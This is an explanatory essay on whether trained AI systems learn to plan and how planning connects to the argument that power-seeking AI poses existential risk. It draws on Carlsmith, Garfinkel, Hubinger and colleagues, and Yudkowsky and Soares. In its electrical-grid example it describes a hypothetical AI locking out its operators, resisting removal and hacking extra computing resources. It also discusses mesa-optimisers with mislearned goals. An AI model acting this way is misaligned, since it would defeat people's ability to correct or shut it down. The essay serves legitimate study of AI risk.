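# Whether trained AI systems learn to plan, and what it means for existential risk

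## Three meanings of planning and the risk argument that uses them

Planning, in the ordinary sense, means predicting the results of different actions and choosing between them on that basis. Someone who wants to get from New York to San Francisco thinks about dates, flights and the drive to the airport before acting, and a chess player imagines the reply to a move before making it. Some AI systems do something like this because programmers built the procedure in. Researchers disagree about whether other systems learn to do it through training alone.

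The disagreement matters because of a well-known argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Very roughly, the argument says that capable AI systems will make plans, that a system that makes plans can work out that power would help it achieve its goal, whatever that is, and that a system with the wrong goal will then have reason to take power from people. The argument could fail in several places, but it requires some kind of planning, and people who discuss it use that word to mean at least three different things.

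### Networks, training and search

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Its input is a set of numbers that represent, say, the stones on a Go board or the words of a question. These numbers pass through a series of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the output of the layer before, and the last layer produces the answer. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. In a plain feedforward network, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, and a forward pass takes the same number of steps however hard the problem is. In a recurrent network, part of the internal state carries over from one step to the next, so the network can keep working on the same input for longer.

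During training, a program sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring how bad its answers are, and adjusting each weight in the direction that would have made them slightly better. In reinforcement learning, the measure is a reward, such as a point for winning a game, and the system has to learn by trial and error which actions lead to it. Training produces a policy, the rule stored in the trained system that turns what it observes into what it does. The weights, and therefore the policy, often stay fixed once people start using the system.

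In reinforcement learning, a model is anything that predicts how the environment will respond to an action. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on the subject, distinguishes planning methods, which use experience simulated by a model, from learning methods, which use experience from the real environment. Model-free reinforcement learning trains a system by reward without building in a model or a search procedure. A network trained this way might still form a world model in its weights, an internal representation of what would follow from different actions, even though no one designed it.

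Tree search is the clearest case of planning that programmers build in. The program starts from the present position and tries a move, then a reply, then a reply to the reply, building a tree of possible futures. It compares where the branches lead and picks a move. The full tree for Go is far too large to explore, so AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, used neural networks to search only part of it. One network proposed likely moves so that the search could ignore most of the others. A second estimated who was winning, which helped the search judge positions before the game was over.

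Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how a successor, AlphaGo Zero, chooses a move. A single network takes in the position and puts out a probability for every legal move together with an estimate of the current player's chance of winning. The search then runs a number of simulations (1,600 per move during training, which took about 0.4 seconds). Each simulation walks down the tree from the current position $s$, at every step taking the move $a$ with the highest value of

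$$Q(s,a) + U(s,a), \qquad U(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

where $Q$ is the average estimate over the positions that simulations have reached through that move, $P$ is the network's initial probability for it, and $N$ counts how often simulations have already taken it. So the search returns to moves that have turned out well, but it also gives a bonus to moves that the network rated highly and that simulations have hardly tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the result feeds back into the $Q$ of every move on the path. At the end, the more often the simulations went through a move, the more likely the program is to play it.

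### From planning to power

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a detailed statement of the risk argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. The argument concerns systems with three properties. The first is advanced capability, meaning that a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. The second is agentic planning, meaning that it "makes and executes plans, in pursuit of objectives", and does so "on the basis of models of the world". The third is strategic awareness, meaning that the models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. A strategically aware planner could predict about as well as a person what would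 happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use the same models to make its plans.

The argument then has six steps: (1) by 2070 it will become possible and affordable to build such systems; (2) there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them; (3) it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy; (4) some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage; (5) some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity; and (6) that disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the probability that all six steps hold at about 5 percent in April 2021 and at more than 10 percent a year later.

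What connects planning to power in this argument is instrumental convergence, the claim that power and resources help with most objectives, so that agents with very different objectives tend to have reason to seek them. Contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up, but it isn't working against the people who are cleaning it up. A capable planner with the wrong objectives might be. That is why the definition includes planning at all: a system that chooses by modelling the effects of its actions is in a position to notice that power would be useful and to act on it. (Whether anyone should expect such systems to be built, Carlsmith treats separately, and he rests much of the case on their usefulness.)

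Carlsmith's definition is looser than it may sound. It is based on a familiar kind of human thinking, such as working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cutting it down. The person uses a model of how actions lead to outcomes, and chooses actions whose outcomes rate highly by some set of criteria. A system counts as planning if what it does is close enough to this to justify the same sort of predictions. It does not need an explicit objective function (a formula inside it for the quantity it pursues) or online learning (changes to its weights while it is in use). It may plan only sometimes, or only once given a task, and its objectives may be complicated and change with circumstances. It may consist of many interacting parts, none of which plans by itself, or do nothing except answer questions. The definition also allows for cases where it is hard to tell whether a system is planning,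 which is reasonable but makes planning harder to test for.

Carlsmith, however, doesn't count writing out a plan as agentic planning unless the system does it as a way of choosing outputs that promote its objectives. A language model (a network trained to predict text) may well write a business plan when given the opening words of an excellent one, but that alone wouldn't count. If a system wrote the same text and then carried it out in pursuit of a goal, that would count. Reading the plan therefore can't show whether a system is planning in this sense, because that depends on how the system uses the plan to make choices.

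He applied the term "agentic planner" fairly generously. He counted AlphaGo, MuZero, which learns its own model of a game in order to plan in it, and, as far as he understood them, various self-driving cars. He was unsure about AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, because he couldn't tell whether it represents the long-term consequences of the flexible strategies it executes over long stretches of play. He excluded thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill. Although AlphaGo plans, it lacks strategic awareness because its models cover only the Go board.

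### AlphaGo with and without its search

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, reviewed Carlsmith's report in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, which includes Carlsmith's replies. Garfinkel's probabilities for the six steps multiply to about 0.4 percent. He had several reasons for being less worried, and he came to suspect that different ideas of planning might explain more of the disagreement about AI risk than people recognise. He couldn't see how a feedforward network with frozen weights could plan, however large it was or however long it was trained. Carlsmith answered that such a network could simulate the results of different actions and decide on that basis, and that it could presumably do whatever people do when they plan a trip.

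They continued in a public discussion, where Garfinkel offered the test case of a deployed version of AlphaGo with its tree search removed. The remaining network receives a board position and outputs move preferences in one forward pass. The version with search simulates different lines of play and uses the simulations to make better decisions. Garfinkel thinks the version without search does nothing like this. Enough training might make it play as well as a person, but the underlying thinking would differ from a person's.

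Search makes these programs play far better. Silver and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero's network in a tournament without search. It always played the move to which it gave the highest probability, and it reached an Elo rating of 3,055. With five seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. A lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 75 percent of games. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) puts top human professionals at around 3,600 to 3,800 and the original AlphaGo, without search, at about 2,200. Ratings from different pools of players don't line up exactly, but the gap is far too big for that to matter.

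*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) measures one network from another Go program, KataGo, at different amounts of search. It estimates that the network plays like a weak professional without search. Eight playouts per move (a playout is one simulated line of the search) add roughly 325 Elo points. With 512 playouts, the gain over no search is about 1,762 points, which puts the network more than 600 points above the top-ranked human. Strength rises roughly with the logarithm of the amount of search. The weights are the same throughout, so none of the gain comes from further training.

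The exchange between Carlsmith and Garfinkel contains three criteria for planning, and the AlphaGo example helps to pull them apart.

Carlsmith himself uses "planning" to mean simulation-guided choice, in which something like simulating outcomes happens and the output depends on it in the right way. He granted that the wording wasn't ideal. It doesn't matter whether the simulating could have gone on longer or whether it leaves a trace. Garfinkel accepted that a feedforward network could conceivably plan in this loose sense, by fitting something equivalent to a search into a single forward pass. He thought this would take a really huge number of layers, far more than eight, because planning tends to involve many steps in sequence. That worry is fair, but eight is a low figure to argue from, since the AlphaGo Zero network that scored 3,055 had 40 blocks, each made of several layers. Garfinkel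 was also unsure that networks would tend to start planning as they got deeper. Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer of the report, expected that they would with enough size and training.

Under Garfinkel's stricter test, the thinking-time criterion, a system plans if its decision improves when it has more time to compute, with no new training. A chess player may first see a move that looks obvious from past experience, then find a better one by imagining games that nobody has played. In an everyday example from the review for Open Philanthropy, a person with several errands to run at once may take an inefficient route, but will probably find a better one if given some time to plan. AlphaGo with tree search passes this test. Without tree search, it can't benefit from more time, because running the forward pass again on the same board produces the same preferences.

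The lasting-improvement criterion requires that, having planned once, the system does better when it meets the same problem again. Carlsmith asked whether an agent that runs simulations to produce an output could do better if it received the same input again, because of the simulations it ran the first time. His own idea of planning didn't require this, but it sounded to him as though Garfinkel's did.

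That reading has some basis in the review, where Garfinkel, drawing loosely on Sutton's textbook, defined planning as a process that uses a simulation to update a system's policy. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* similarly defines planning as any computation that takes a model as input and produces or improves a policy. If a policy is a stored rule covering every input, then improving it means doing better next time. The chapter gives the example of Dyna-Q, a program that learns its way through a small maze of 47 squares. After each real step, it also takes some number of imaginary steps, using a model built from its experience, and updates its stored estimate of how good each action is as though the imaginary steps had really happened. The program needed about 25 runs to get close to its best performance with no imaginary steps, about five runs with five imaginary steps per real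 step, and three runs with 50. The improvements to the stored estimates remain after the planning ends.

Yet lasting improvement is hard to reconcile with the rest of what Garfinkel wrote. His standard example of a planner is AlphaGo with tree search, and a deployed AlphaGo with fixed weights learns nothing from having searched a position. He also said he would change his mind about trained networks if there were evidence that they perform dramatically better with more time to think. Thinking time is therefore a better guide to his view than lasting improvement. He probably meant something more temporary by "policy". The network's first guess at a move is one policy, the search replaces it with a better one for the position on the board, and the better one is gone once the program has moved. Silver and colleagues use the word this way when they call tree search a "policy improvement operator".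 Carlsmith remarked in his replies that he wasn't sure what Garfinkel counted as part of the policy, and much of the misunderstanding seems to come from that ambiguity.

Reinforcement learning researchers use a related pair of terms. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes decision-time planning, in which an agent uses a model to improve its behaviour directly while it acts, from background planning, in which it uses a model to improve itself while it isn't interacting with the real environment. Background planning, of which Dyna-Q is an example, is close to the lasting-improvement criterion. Decision-time planning is close to the thinking-time criterion but slightly broader, because it includes systems that simulate outcomes for a fixed number of steps before every action and can't use extra time. *Interpreting Emergent Planning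 in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the field's usual definition of decision-time planning requires an explicit world model, which excludes model-free networks whatever goes on inside them. The paper's own definition drops this requirement.

### Four cases

| | Simulation-guided choice | Thinking-time criterion | Lasting-improvement criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No |
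| AlphaGo without tree search | Possible, not settled by its play | No | No |
| AlphaGo with tree search | Yes | Yes | Not once deployed |
| Person thinking about the same chess position on two days | Yes | Yes | Usually |

Even the loosest criterion excludes some systems, such as a thermostat. A thermostat reliably returns the room to a target temperature, but it only compares the present reading with a set point. It doesn't represent the future, so extra time would not improve what it does.

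AlphaGo's architecture is enough to show that, without search, it fails the two strict tests. The architecture and the moves don't show whether it makes simulation-guided choices, because the same good move could come from a learned pattern or from a few steps of lookahead within its layers. Carlsmith and Garfinkel could therefore agree on every fact about the program's architecture and playing strength and still disagree about whether it plans.

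For AlphaGo with search, the answer in the last column depends on what counts as the system. If someone shows the deployed program the same position on Monday and on Tuesday, the second search starts from the same first guess as the first. During the training of AlphaGo Zero, however, the results of search do last. DeepMind (2017) describes a network that starts with no knowledge of Go and learns by playing against itself in combination with a search. After the games, as Silver and colleagues explain, training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

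$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises the gap between the network's estimate $v$ and the actual result $z$. The second pulls the network's move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ towards the probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ produced by the search, and the third keeps the weights $\theta$ from growing too large. When a similar position comes up later, the network's first guess already contains some of what the search found. Training a network to give directly the answers that search would otherwise compute each time is called amortisation. So the program and its training procedure together meet all three criteria, while the finished player meets two and the bare network meets one at most.

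Human planning normally fits all three meanings at once. Someone who studies a chess position on Monday imagines continuations, chooses a better move because they took longer, and remembers on Tuesday that the tempting sacrifice loses a rook. Carlsmith agreed that human planning generally works like this. This overlap is probably why people use one word for all three, since they had little reason to separate the meanings before some machines planned in one sense but not another. It also makes human planning a risky guide to AI, because evidence that a system plans in one sense is not evidence that it plans in the others.

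Carlsmith drew two questions from the exchange: which kinds of planning do tasks require, and are those the kinds that make an AI system dangerous? Both questions have to be answered separately for each kind of planning.

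## The case that capable systems will plan and so may seek power

Carlsmith had already answered the first of these questions in his report. He thinks that many of the tasks people want AI to do either require planning, by which he means simulation-guided choice, or go much better with it. Other writers reach a similar conclusion by arguing, roughly, that if training keeps whatever performs best, and planners perform best, then training will eventually produce planners. Neither argument assumes that anyone wants a dangerous system.

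### Three reasons to expect planners

Planning is a general way to bring about a particular result, and Carlsmith thinks it is most valuable in complicated, new situations that leave little room for trial and error. A company can't launch the same product ten thousand times and keep whatever worked, so someone has to predict how customers will respond and choose on that basis. Designing an experiment or pursuing a political goal requires the same kind of planning, and so do many of the smaller tasks involved, such as deciding what information to gather and how to divide up the money. He argues that AI systems that can't plan will be severely limited in what they can do.

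Strategic awareness is useful for much the same jobs, because they involve other people. A system that runs a business strategy needs an accurate picture of competitors, regulators and customers, including who has power over what. Systems that only answer questions may also benefit from planning. To predict an event well, for instance, a sophisticated system might have to plan which data to look at and which lines of reasoning to follow.

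Splitting the work between simpler systems doesn't necessarily avoid planning. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's long-term strategy with four systems. One generates plans, one predicts how each plan would affect the company's earnings, one predicts whether a panel of human judges would find the plan legal and ethical, and one divides the plan into tasks. Together the four systems plan, even though none of them does so alone. People could do some of the steps as a check on the rest, but there would be pressure to replace them once they slowed the process down.

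His second reason is that planners may be the most efficient systems to build, even for tasks that don't need planning. Similarly, if flammable wood is the only affordable material for tables, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if customers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones. Many useful tasks come with too little data to train a separate system for each. It might then be more efficient to train one system that learns new tasks quickly, and the best way to do that might be to train planners with a broad understanding of the world and adjust them for particular jobs. Strategic awareness is especially hard to leave out, because developers teach systems about the world by training them on huge amounts of internet text, from which they can also learn about their own situation.

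Planning might also arise as a by-product of training on a task that doesn't seem to require it, such as predicting text. A network that predicts text well enough might make and carry out plans internally, and its designers might be unable to tell. A system could also infer strategically important facts from data that seemed harmless. Or several simple systems could interact in ways that amount to planning, although nobody designed them to.

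Carlsmith puts the most weight on usefulness, and the other two reasons are weaker without it. He expects planning to appear as a by-product largely to the extent that it is a useful kind of thinking, and the argument from available techniques could stop holding when the techniques change. If systems that plan with strategic awareness turned out not to be uniquely useful for the tasks people want done, he would find this "a substantial source of comfort". He cautions, among other things, that people have a poor record of guessing which abilities a task requires. He also told Garfinkel that some of his reasons may apply less to planning that meets the lasting-improvement criterion.

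### Planning as a product of hard optimisation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about existential risk from AI, has a more general version of the by-product argument. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an undated article that Carlsmith attributes to him, defines consequentialist reasoning as choosing an action because one predicts that it will lead to an outcome one prefers, whether or not that outcome is morally good. This is nearly the same as simulation-guided choice. A chess program does it within chess, while people do it across domains. For example, someone might make a chess move to win a tournament, collect the prize money, rent a car and drive to the supermarket for milk.

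Yudkowsky claims that this kind of reasoning may be, to some extent, "a convergent or default outcome of optimizing anything hard enough". Optimising here means searching through possible designs and keeping those that score well. A general enough space of designs includes some that reason about consequences, and these will be among the most effective, so a hard enough search for almost anything is likely to find them. His example is natural selection, which has no model of the future and only preserves genes that helped organisms reproduce in the past. It still eventually produced people, who model the future and use those models to plan.

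He separates planners from systems that only resemble them, which he calls pseudoconsequentialist. A program that has learned to play the video game Pong may have no model of what happens when it moves the paddle. It may just repeat whatever won before, which works about as well as planning while the game stays the same. This distinction weakens the evolution example. Natural selection has worked on plants for as long as on the ancestors of people, without making plants into planners. The human case is good evidence that hard optimisation can produce planners, but whether it does so by default must depend on the task and the surroundings.

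Yudkowsky also thinks it would be hard to remove planning from an AI system and keep the system useful. Developers could build a system that only answers questions, but people would ask it for plans and carry them out. In an imagined conversation in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, someone asks such a system how to cure cancer, and the narrator guesses that the answer will involve agents acquiring power in an unfriendly way. Developers could instead train a system to imitate a person, but people plan, so an accurate imitation would have to represent planning somewhere.

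Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another reviewer of Carlsmith's report, restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Resources for Chapter 3*, on the book's website, says that AIs that can do impressive enough things will tend to want things. By this Yudkowsky and Soares mean that AIs will reliably steer events towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change, not that they will have feelings. A sceptical blog post, Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), accepts that the claim is about how to reason about AI, not about whether a computer has desires of its own.

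Wanting in this sense covers more than planning. *The Road to Wanting*, another supplement to the book, counts even a thermostat as a very simple case. The argument for planning itself compares two drivers. One memorises each route as a list of turns, and the other learns a street map and works out routes from it. A town with 100 destinations has 9,900 different trips from one place to another. The first driver would need a list for each trip and would be stuck whenever a road closed. The second needs only the map and a method for finding a path. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a system gets real benefits as it moves from memorised responses towards a model of the world plus a search for good plans.

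### When training would favour search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a more exact account of when training would produce something like the map and not the lists. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective, and that represents that objective explicitly. Training is an optimiser, because it searches through possible weights. If training produces a network that is also an optimiser, that network is called a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"). This definition of an optimiser is narrower than Carlsmith's definition of planning, which doesn't require an explicit objective. A system can also get good results without being an optimiser. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because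 a person designed it to, not because it searches for anything.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" first argues that search can help a system generalise, meaning perform well in situations that did not come up in training. The paper measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining possibilities. If only one policy in 1,024 is good enough, finding it takes 10 bits. Training can supply these bits in advance by selecting good weights, or the network can supply them while it runs by selecting good actions. In 2019 developers generally used far more computation to train a network than to run it, which favoured doing the work in advance. But the optimisation done in training has to work for every situation, whereas a search only has to find a good action for the current one. The advantage of search therefore grows as situations become more varied.

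Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model. Suppose that there are $N$ situations and that each needs a completely different policy. Training supplies $P$ bits in total. It costs $f(x)$ of these to produce a network that can supply $x$ bits by itself whenever it runs, and training spreads the remainder evenly over the $N$ situations. The best amount of search is then

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right], \qquad f(x) \le P$$

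The first term shrinks as $N$ grows and the second doesn't. The paper leaves $f$ open, but $f(x) = x^2$ and $P = 100$ illustrate the effect. With one situation, the best choice is half a bit of search, which gives 100.25 bits in total, hardly more than the 100 without search. With 10 situations, the best choice is 5 bits of search, and each situation gets 12.5 bits instead of the 10 it would get without search. With 20 situations, the best choice is to use all of the training to produce search, and each situation gets 10 bits instead of 5.

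This argument depends heavily on the assumption that the situations have nothing in common. Go positions have a lot in common, which is why AlphaGo Zero's network can play well without search on a board it has never seen. Variety seems to push training towards search, but we can't use the model to predict how far it does so in a particular task.

The second part of the argument is about compression, and it requires less variety in the training tasks. Training tends to favour simple solutions, partly because a network has limited room in its weights. A method for finding good answers can be much shorter than a list of them. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training a network to get through a single maze. If the maze is long enough, describing every turn takes more space than describing a general method for solving any maze. A training procedure that strongly favoured short descriptions might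 therefore produce a network that could solve any maze, even though it had trained on only one.

Daniel Kokotajlo had a similar reason for expecting big enough networks to start planning. He agreed that AlphaGo without its tree search probably doesn't simulate moves in much detail, but he thought a larger version with more training eventually would. He expected this because he thought the simplest circuit that scores well in training would be one that simulates moves.

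One problem with Kokotajlo's version is that a procedure can be simple to describe but take many steps to run. A tree search program is short because it can repeat the same few lines thousands of times. A plain feedforward network has to finish in a fixed number of steps, and it has separate weights for each layer, so every repetition takes up more of the network. Search therefore isn't necessarily the simplest thing for such a network to learn just because a search program is short. Kokotajlo could still be right, since bigger networks have more room for the repetitions.

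Hubinger and colleagues list several other conditions that would make a searching network more or less likely. The table combines them with the two already discussed.

| Condition | Effect on learned search | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Varied situations with many branches | More likely | Search can fit the action to each case |
| Complex behaviour with a common structure | More likely | A search method is shorter than the behaviour it produces |
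| People in the environment | More likely | A network that models people's planning may reuse the same machinery to plan |
| Narrow tasks | Less likely | Simple learned rules may be enough |
| A path of gradual improvement towards search | More likely | Training changes the weights in small steps |
| A large network, or one that can perform many kinds of computation | More likely | Training has more possible algorithms to find |
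| Strong preference for simple solutions | More likely | It rewards compression |
| Penalty for computing time | Less likely | It favours answers worked out in advance |
| Memory from one step to the next | More likely | The network can store partial results and keep working |
| Search already built in by programmers | Less likely | Learned search has less to add |

Memory is also the condition most relevant to the thinking-time criterion, because a network that can store partial results could in principle use extra time to improve its decision.

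The most serious obstacle to training producing a planner seems to be what Hubinger and colleagues call reachability, the need for a gradual path. Half of a search algorithm may be no better than none, in which case training would not favor it and might never produce a whole one. Yudkowsky and Soares give a reasonable answer in *The Road to Wanting*. A mouse's brain is bigger and more flexible than a spider's and uses more energy. If flexibility had been worthless below the human level, they argue, mice would have kept brains the size of a spider's, so a little planning must already have been useful. That is decent evidence about animals, but training a network is a different process, and the question needs experiments. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues expected learned search mainly in systems more advanced than those that existed then. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, in *Reverse-engineering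 a neural network that plans*, have since presented a network as a "mesa-optimizer model organism", meaning a simple example for studying learned search.

### Imitation as an alternative

Language models complicate these arguments, since a model trained on human text may produce a clever plan only because people have written similar ones. Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that an AI that founded innovative companies and ran them for years couldn't be choosing its actions at random, so something would have to explain how it finds actions that work. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, roughly AI far more capable than people.) He sees only two realistic explanations. Either the system has objectives about the future and searches for actions that achieve them, or it imitates people. He attributes almost all of current language models' abilities to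 imitation, and he concludes that they aren't ruthless by default because the people they imitate mostly aren't.

Byrnes doesn't find this very reassuring, because he thinks language models will never get far beyond human knowledge while they depend on imitation. If they go on depending on it, he expects another kind of AI to get there eventually. If someone finds a way to take language models that far, he thinks it will be by having them search for whatever achieves an objective. In his view, this kind of search tends to make mild objectives ruthless, so that "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying".

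In the comments on his post, he supports this by imagining millions of language models sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and asking whether they could develop new science and technology as people have. He argues that they would constantly have to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would accumulate, so something would have to select ideas by their results.

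That is plausible, but such systems wouldn't necessarily be ruthless. A commenter pointed out that people also invent things by thinking about consequences and their social instincts restrain them, so a system that imitated how people invent might acquire the restraint too. Byrnes replied that language models can imitate what a person knows before and after a month of study, but not the process of learning in between, at least not in a way that carries over to new subjects. The commenter also noted that developers increasingly use reinforcement learning on language models, which makes it less safe to assume that the models' abilities come mostly from imitation. More reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily mean that the models plan. Byrnes counts most reinforcement learning as consequentialist, and reward can teach a system ruthless habits without the system simulating anything when it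 acts.

### From planning to power on an electrical grid

Even if capable systems do plan, it takes a further step to conclude that they will seek power. Carlsmith sets out this step as a conditional. Suppose that in some circumstance:

- (a) a system plans in pursuit of problematic objectives;
- (b) seeking power would promote those objectives;
- (c) the models it plans with put it in a position to recognise this.

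Then, he thinks, people should expect the system to seek power in that circumstance by default. Power is so widely useful partly because it gives an agent more options, which makes it more likely that one of them leads to an outcome the agent rates highly.

He gives the example of a system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers intend it to supply both town A and town B, but a problem with its objectives makes it send electricity only to town A during certain storms. This could do a lot of harm in town B, but it doesn't threaten the future of humanity, because the system as described isn't trying to gain or keep power. The operators can presumably switch it off and repair it.

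Suppose instead that the system has only learned a bad rule, which cuts off town B whenever sensors report a certain kind of storm. The system isn't planning, so (a) fails, and the operators can remove the rule without resistance.

Now suppose the system does plan. It predicts how much electricity each possible action would deliver to town A and picks the action that delivers the most, so (a) holds. Whether (b) holds depends on the circumstances. If town A already has all the electricity it can use and nobody is going to interfere, gaining more power may not help. But if the operators are about to divert electricity back to town B, keeping control of the grid would get town A more electricity. Extra computing capacity might also help by improving the system's calculations.

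Even then, the system's model may cover only power lines, demand and weather. The system then can't predict what the operators will do or evaluate a plan to stop them, so (c) fails, as it would for AlphaGo. If the model also covers the operators, their controls and computers elsewhere, all three conditions hold. The system could predict that town A will lose electricity when the operators step in, and that locking them out would prevent this. Carlsmith mentions that power-seeking here might involve hacking into more computing resources or resisting attempts to remove the system's influence over the grid. The system's objective is still to supply electricity to town A, and nobody has had to give it a desire for power.

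Condition (a) could hold even though designers are unlikely to choose a problematic objective on purpose, because they might reward the right behaviour and still get the wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues describe a system that gets a reward for reaching the door in a maze, where every door in training happens to be red. It could learn to look for doors or for red things, and both would earn the same reward. If it later encountered a blue door and some red objects, it might navigate very competently to a red object instead of the door. The grid system could acquire its fault in the same way if, for example, town B happened to have its own generators running in every training storm.

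Soares argues in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* that hitting a difficult target in the real world takes something that looks like wanting, though what is wanted need not be the target itself. For example, early humans wanted good meals, warm nights and friends who admired them. Together these wants led to reproductive success, but the descendants of those humans later invented birth control.

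Simple systems provide some evidence that controlling resources can help achieve objectives that don't mention them. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide and seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders got rewards only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders nevertheless learned to grab the blocks and lock them in place as barriers. When the seekers began using ramps to get over the barriers, the hiders learned to take the ramps first. It isn't clear how much planning the agents did, so the experiment supports (b) better than it supports the conditional as a whole.

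The conditional describes what to expect by default and can have exceptions. Carlsmith calls instrumental convergence an empirical claim, not a conceptual one. The grid system might rate any plan that involved unintended power-seeking so low that (b) failed, or training might produce a planner that never considered such plans. He also warns that the prediction may not hold for systems that plan only in a weak or loose sense.

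People plan all the time but mostly don't try to take over anything. Carlsmith argues that this has a lot to do with their circumstances. Few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, because the likely return on the effort is too low, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. People also have roughly the same abilities as those around them, live under laws, and often regard taking power from others as wrong. A much more capable AI system might be able to get power as easily as picking up the cheque, and it would regard some ways of getting power as wrong only if its developers had managed to train it to.

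## The case that trained systems may do without dangerous planning

The grid system in Carlsmith's example becomes dangerous because it plans, and because its plans serve an objective its operators don't share. Some sceptics doubt that trained networks can plan very much, or that they need to. Others expect AI systems to plan constantly, but only for whatever task someone has just given them.

### Too few steps in a forward pass

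Garfinkel's doubt about feedforward networks is based on how many steps they can compute in sequence. Each step of looking ahead depends on the result of the previous one, and a forward pass has a limited number of layers. Wider layers let a network consider more moves in parallel, but not follow a longer chain of moves.

Kokotajlo agreed that eight layers wouldn't be enough for serious pondering. People take several seconds over it, he pointed out, and often minutes, at something like 100 sequential steps per second. On that figure, ten seconds of thought comes to about 1,000 steps, while a network with 100 layers gets the equivalent of one second. (This is a very crude comparison, since nobody knows how much a layer does compared with a step in the brain.)

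Another participant in the discussion replied that search doesn't add that much, because most of the benefit comes from the first few positions it examines. In the KataGo measurements, each of the first eight playouts did add far more strength than each later one, but together those eight brought less than a fifth of the gain from 512. A network that fitted a little lookahead into its layers might play noticeably better than one with none, but still much worse than a program with a proper search.

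The same participant pointed out that a designer can run one block of layers several times, which adds steps without adding weights. It is then hard to say whether the network is feedforward or recurrent. Repeating layers also removes much of the difficulty of storing a search in a plain network. If the number of repetitions can vary, such a network could meet the thinking-time criterion.

Garfinkel didn't put much practical weight on the question. He expected feedforward networks to matter less than other kinds, and he raised them mainly to separate different ideas of planning. Giving the question little weight seems right, because a language model runs a new forward pass for each word or piece of a word it writes. Each pass can use what the earlier ones wrote, so the number of steps grows with the length of the text. Theorems about networks of fixed depth set firmer limits than a count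 of layers does. Researchers have since found some lookahead inside trained networks. Fixed depth limits how much planning fits into one pass, but it doesn't rule planning out.

### Reasoning from how people do things

Even if networks can plan, they may not need to. Carlsmith thinks many useful tasks call for planning, but he concedes that people have often argued that AI systems will need a certain ability to do a task because humans use that ability to do it. His impression is that the track record of such claims is "quite poor".

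Carlsmith gives examples of behavior that seems to require planning or broad understanding but may not. Someone who watched a person play StarCraft, building up an economy and an army to attack much later, would probably conclude that the game takes high-level planning, and the same is true of writing complex code. Yet it was unclear whether AlphaStar or language models like GPT-3 planned at all. Driving seems to require a broad understanding of what is going on, but the self-driving cars of 2021 managed without much of it. As far as he understood, they combined a route planner, which used a fairly crude model of the world, with short-term predictions about the road. Squirrels bury nuts for the winter, which looks like foresight, but they did not think of it themselves.

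His explanation is that evolution shaped human abilities under very different constraints from the ones that shape AI. In the discussion with Garfinkel, he admitted that his intuitions were surprised by how much a system can do in a "sphexish" way. (The word comes from *Sphex*, a wasp known for repeating a fixed routine even when it has become pointless.)

These examples are weaker than they look, though. If nobody knows whether AlphaStar plans, it doesn't count as a failed prediction. It also practised on an enormous number of games, just as natural selection has tested nut-burying on huge numbers of squirrels. Planning should matter least under those conditions, because trial and error can find what works without it. A company launching a new product has no such record to draw on. The code example is also out of date, since current coding systems often write out their reasoning as they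 go, which GPT-3 didn't. Driving is probably the best of the four. The track record is a good reason to distrust anyone who says a particular task obviously requires planning, but it doesn't show that new and complicated tasks can be done without it.

A more radical possibility is that humans don't have a general ability to plan either. On this view, what looks like planning is a collection of separate habits that people pick up from each other. Someone finishing school looks at colleges because that is what people do at that age, or because it fits the kind of person they want to be, rather than because they worked backwards from a long-term goal. A startup founder in Silicon Valley takes on a role that includes working hard, asking for help and talking about goals. Such habits look purposeful because they spread by cultural selection. People whose habits happened to achieve things gained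 status, and others copied them.

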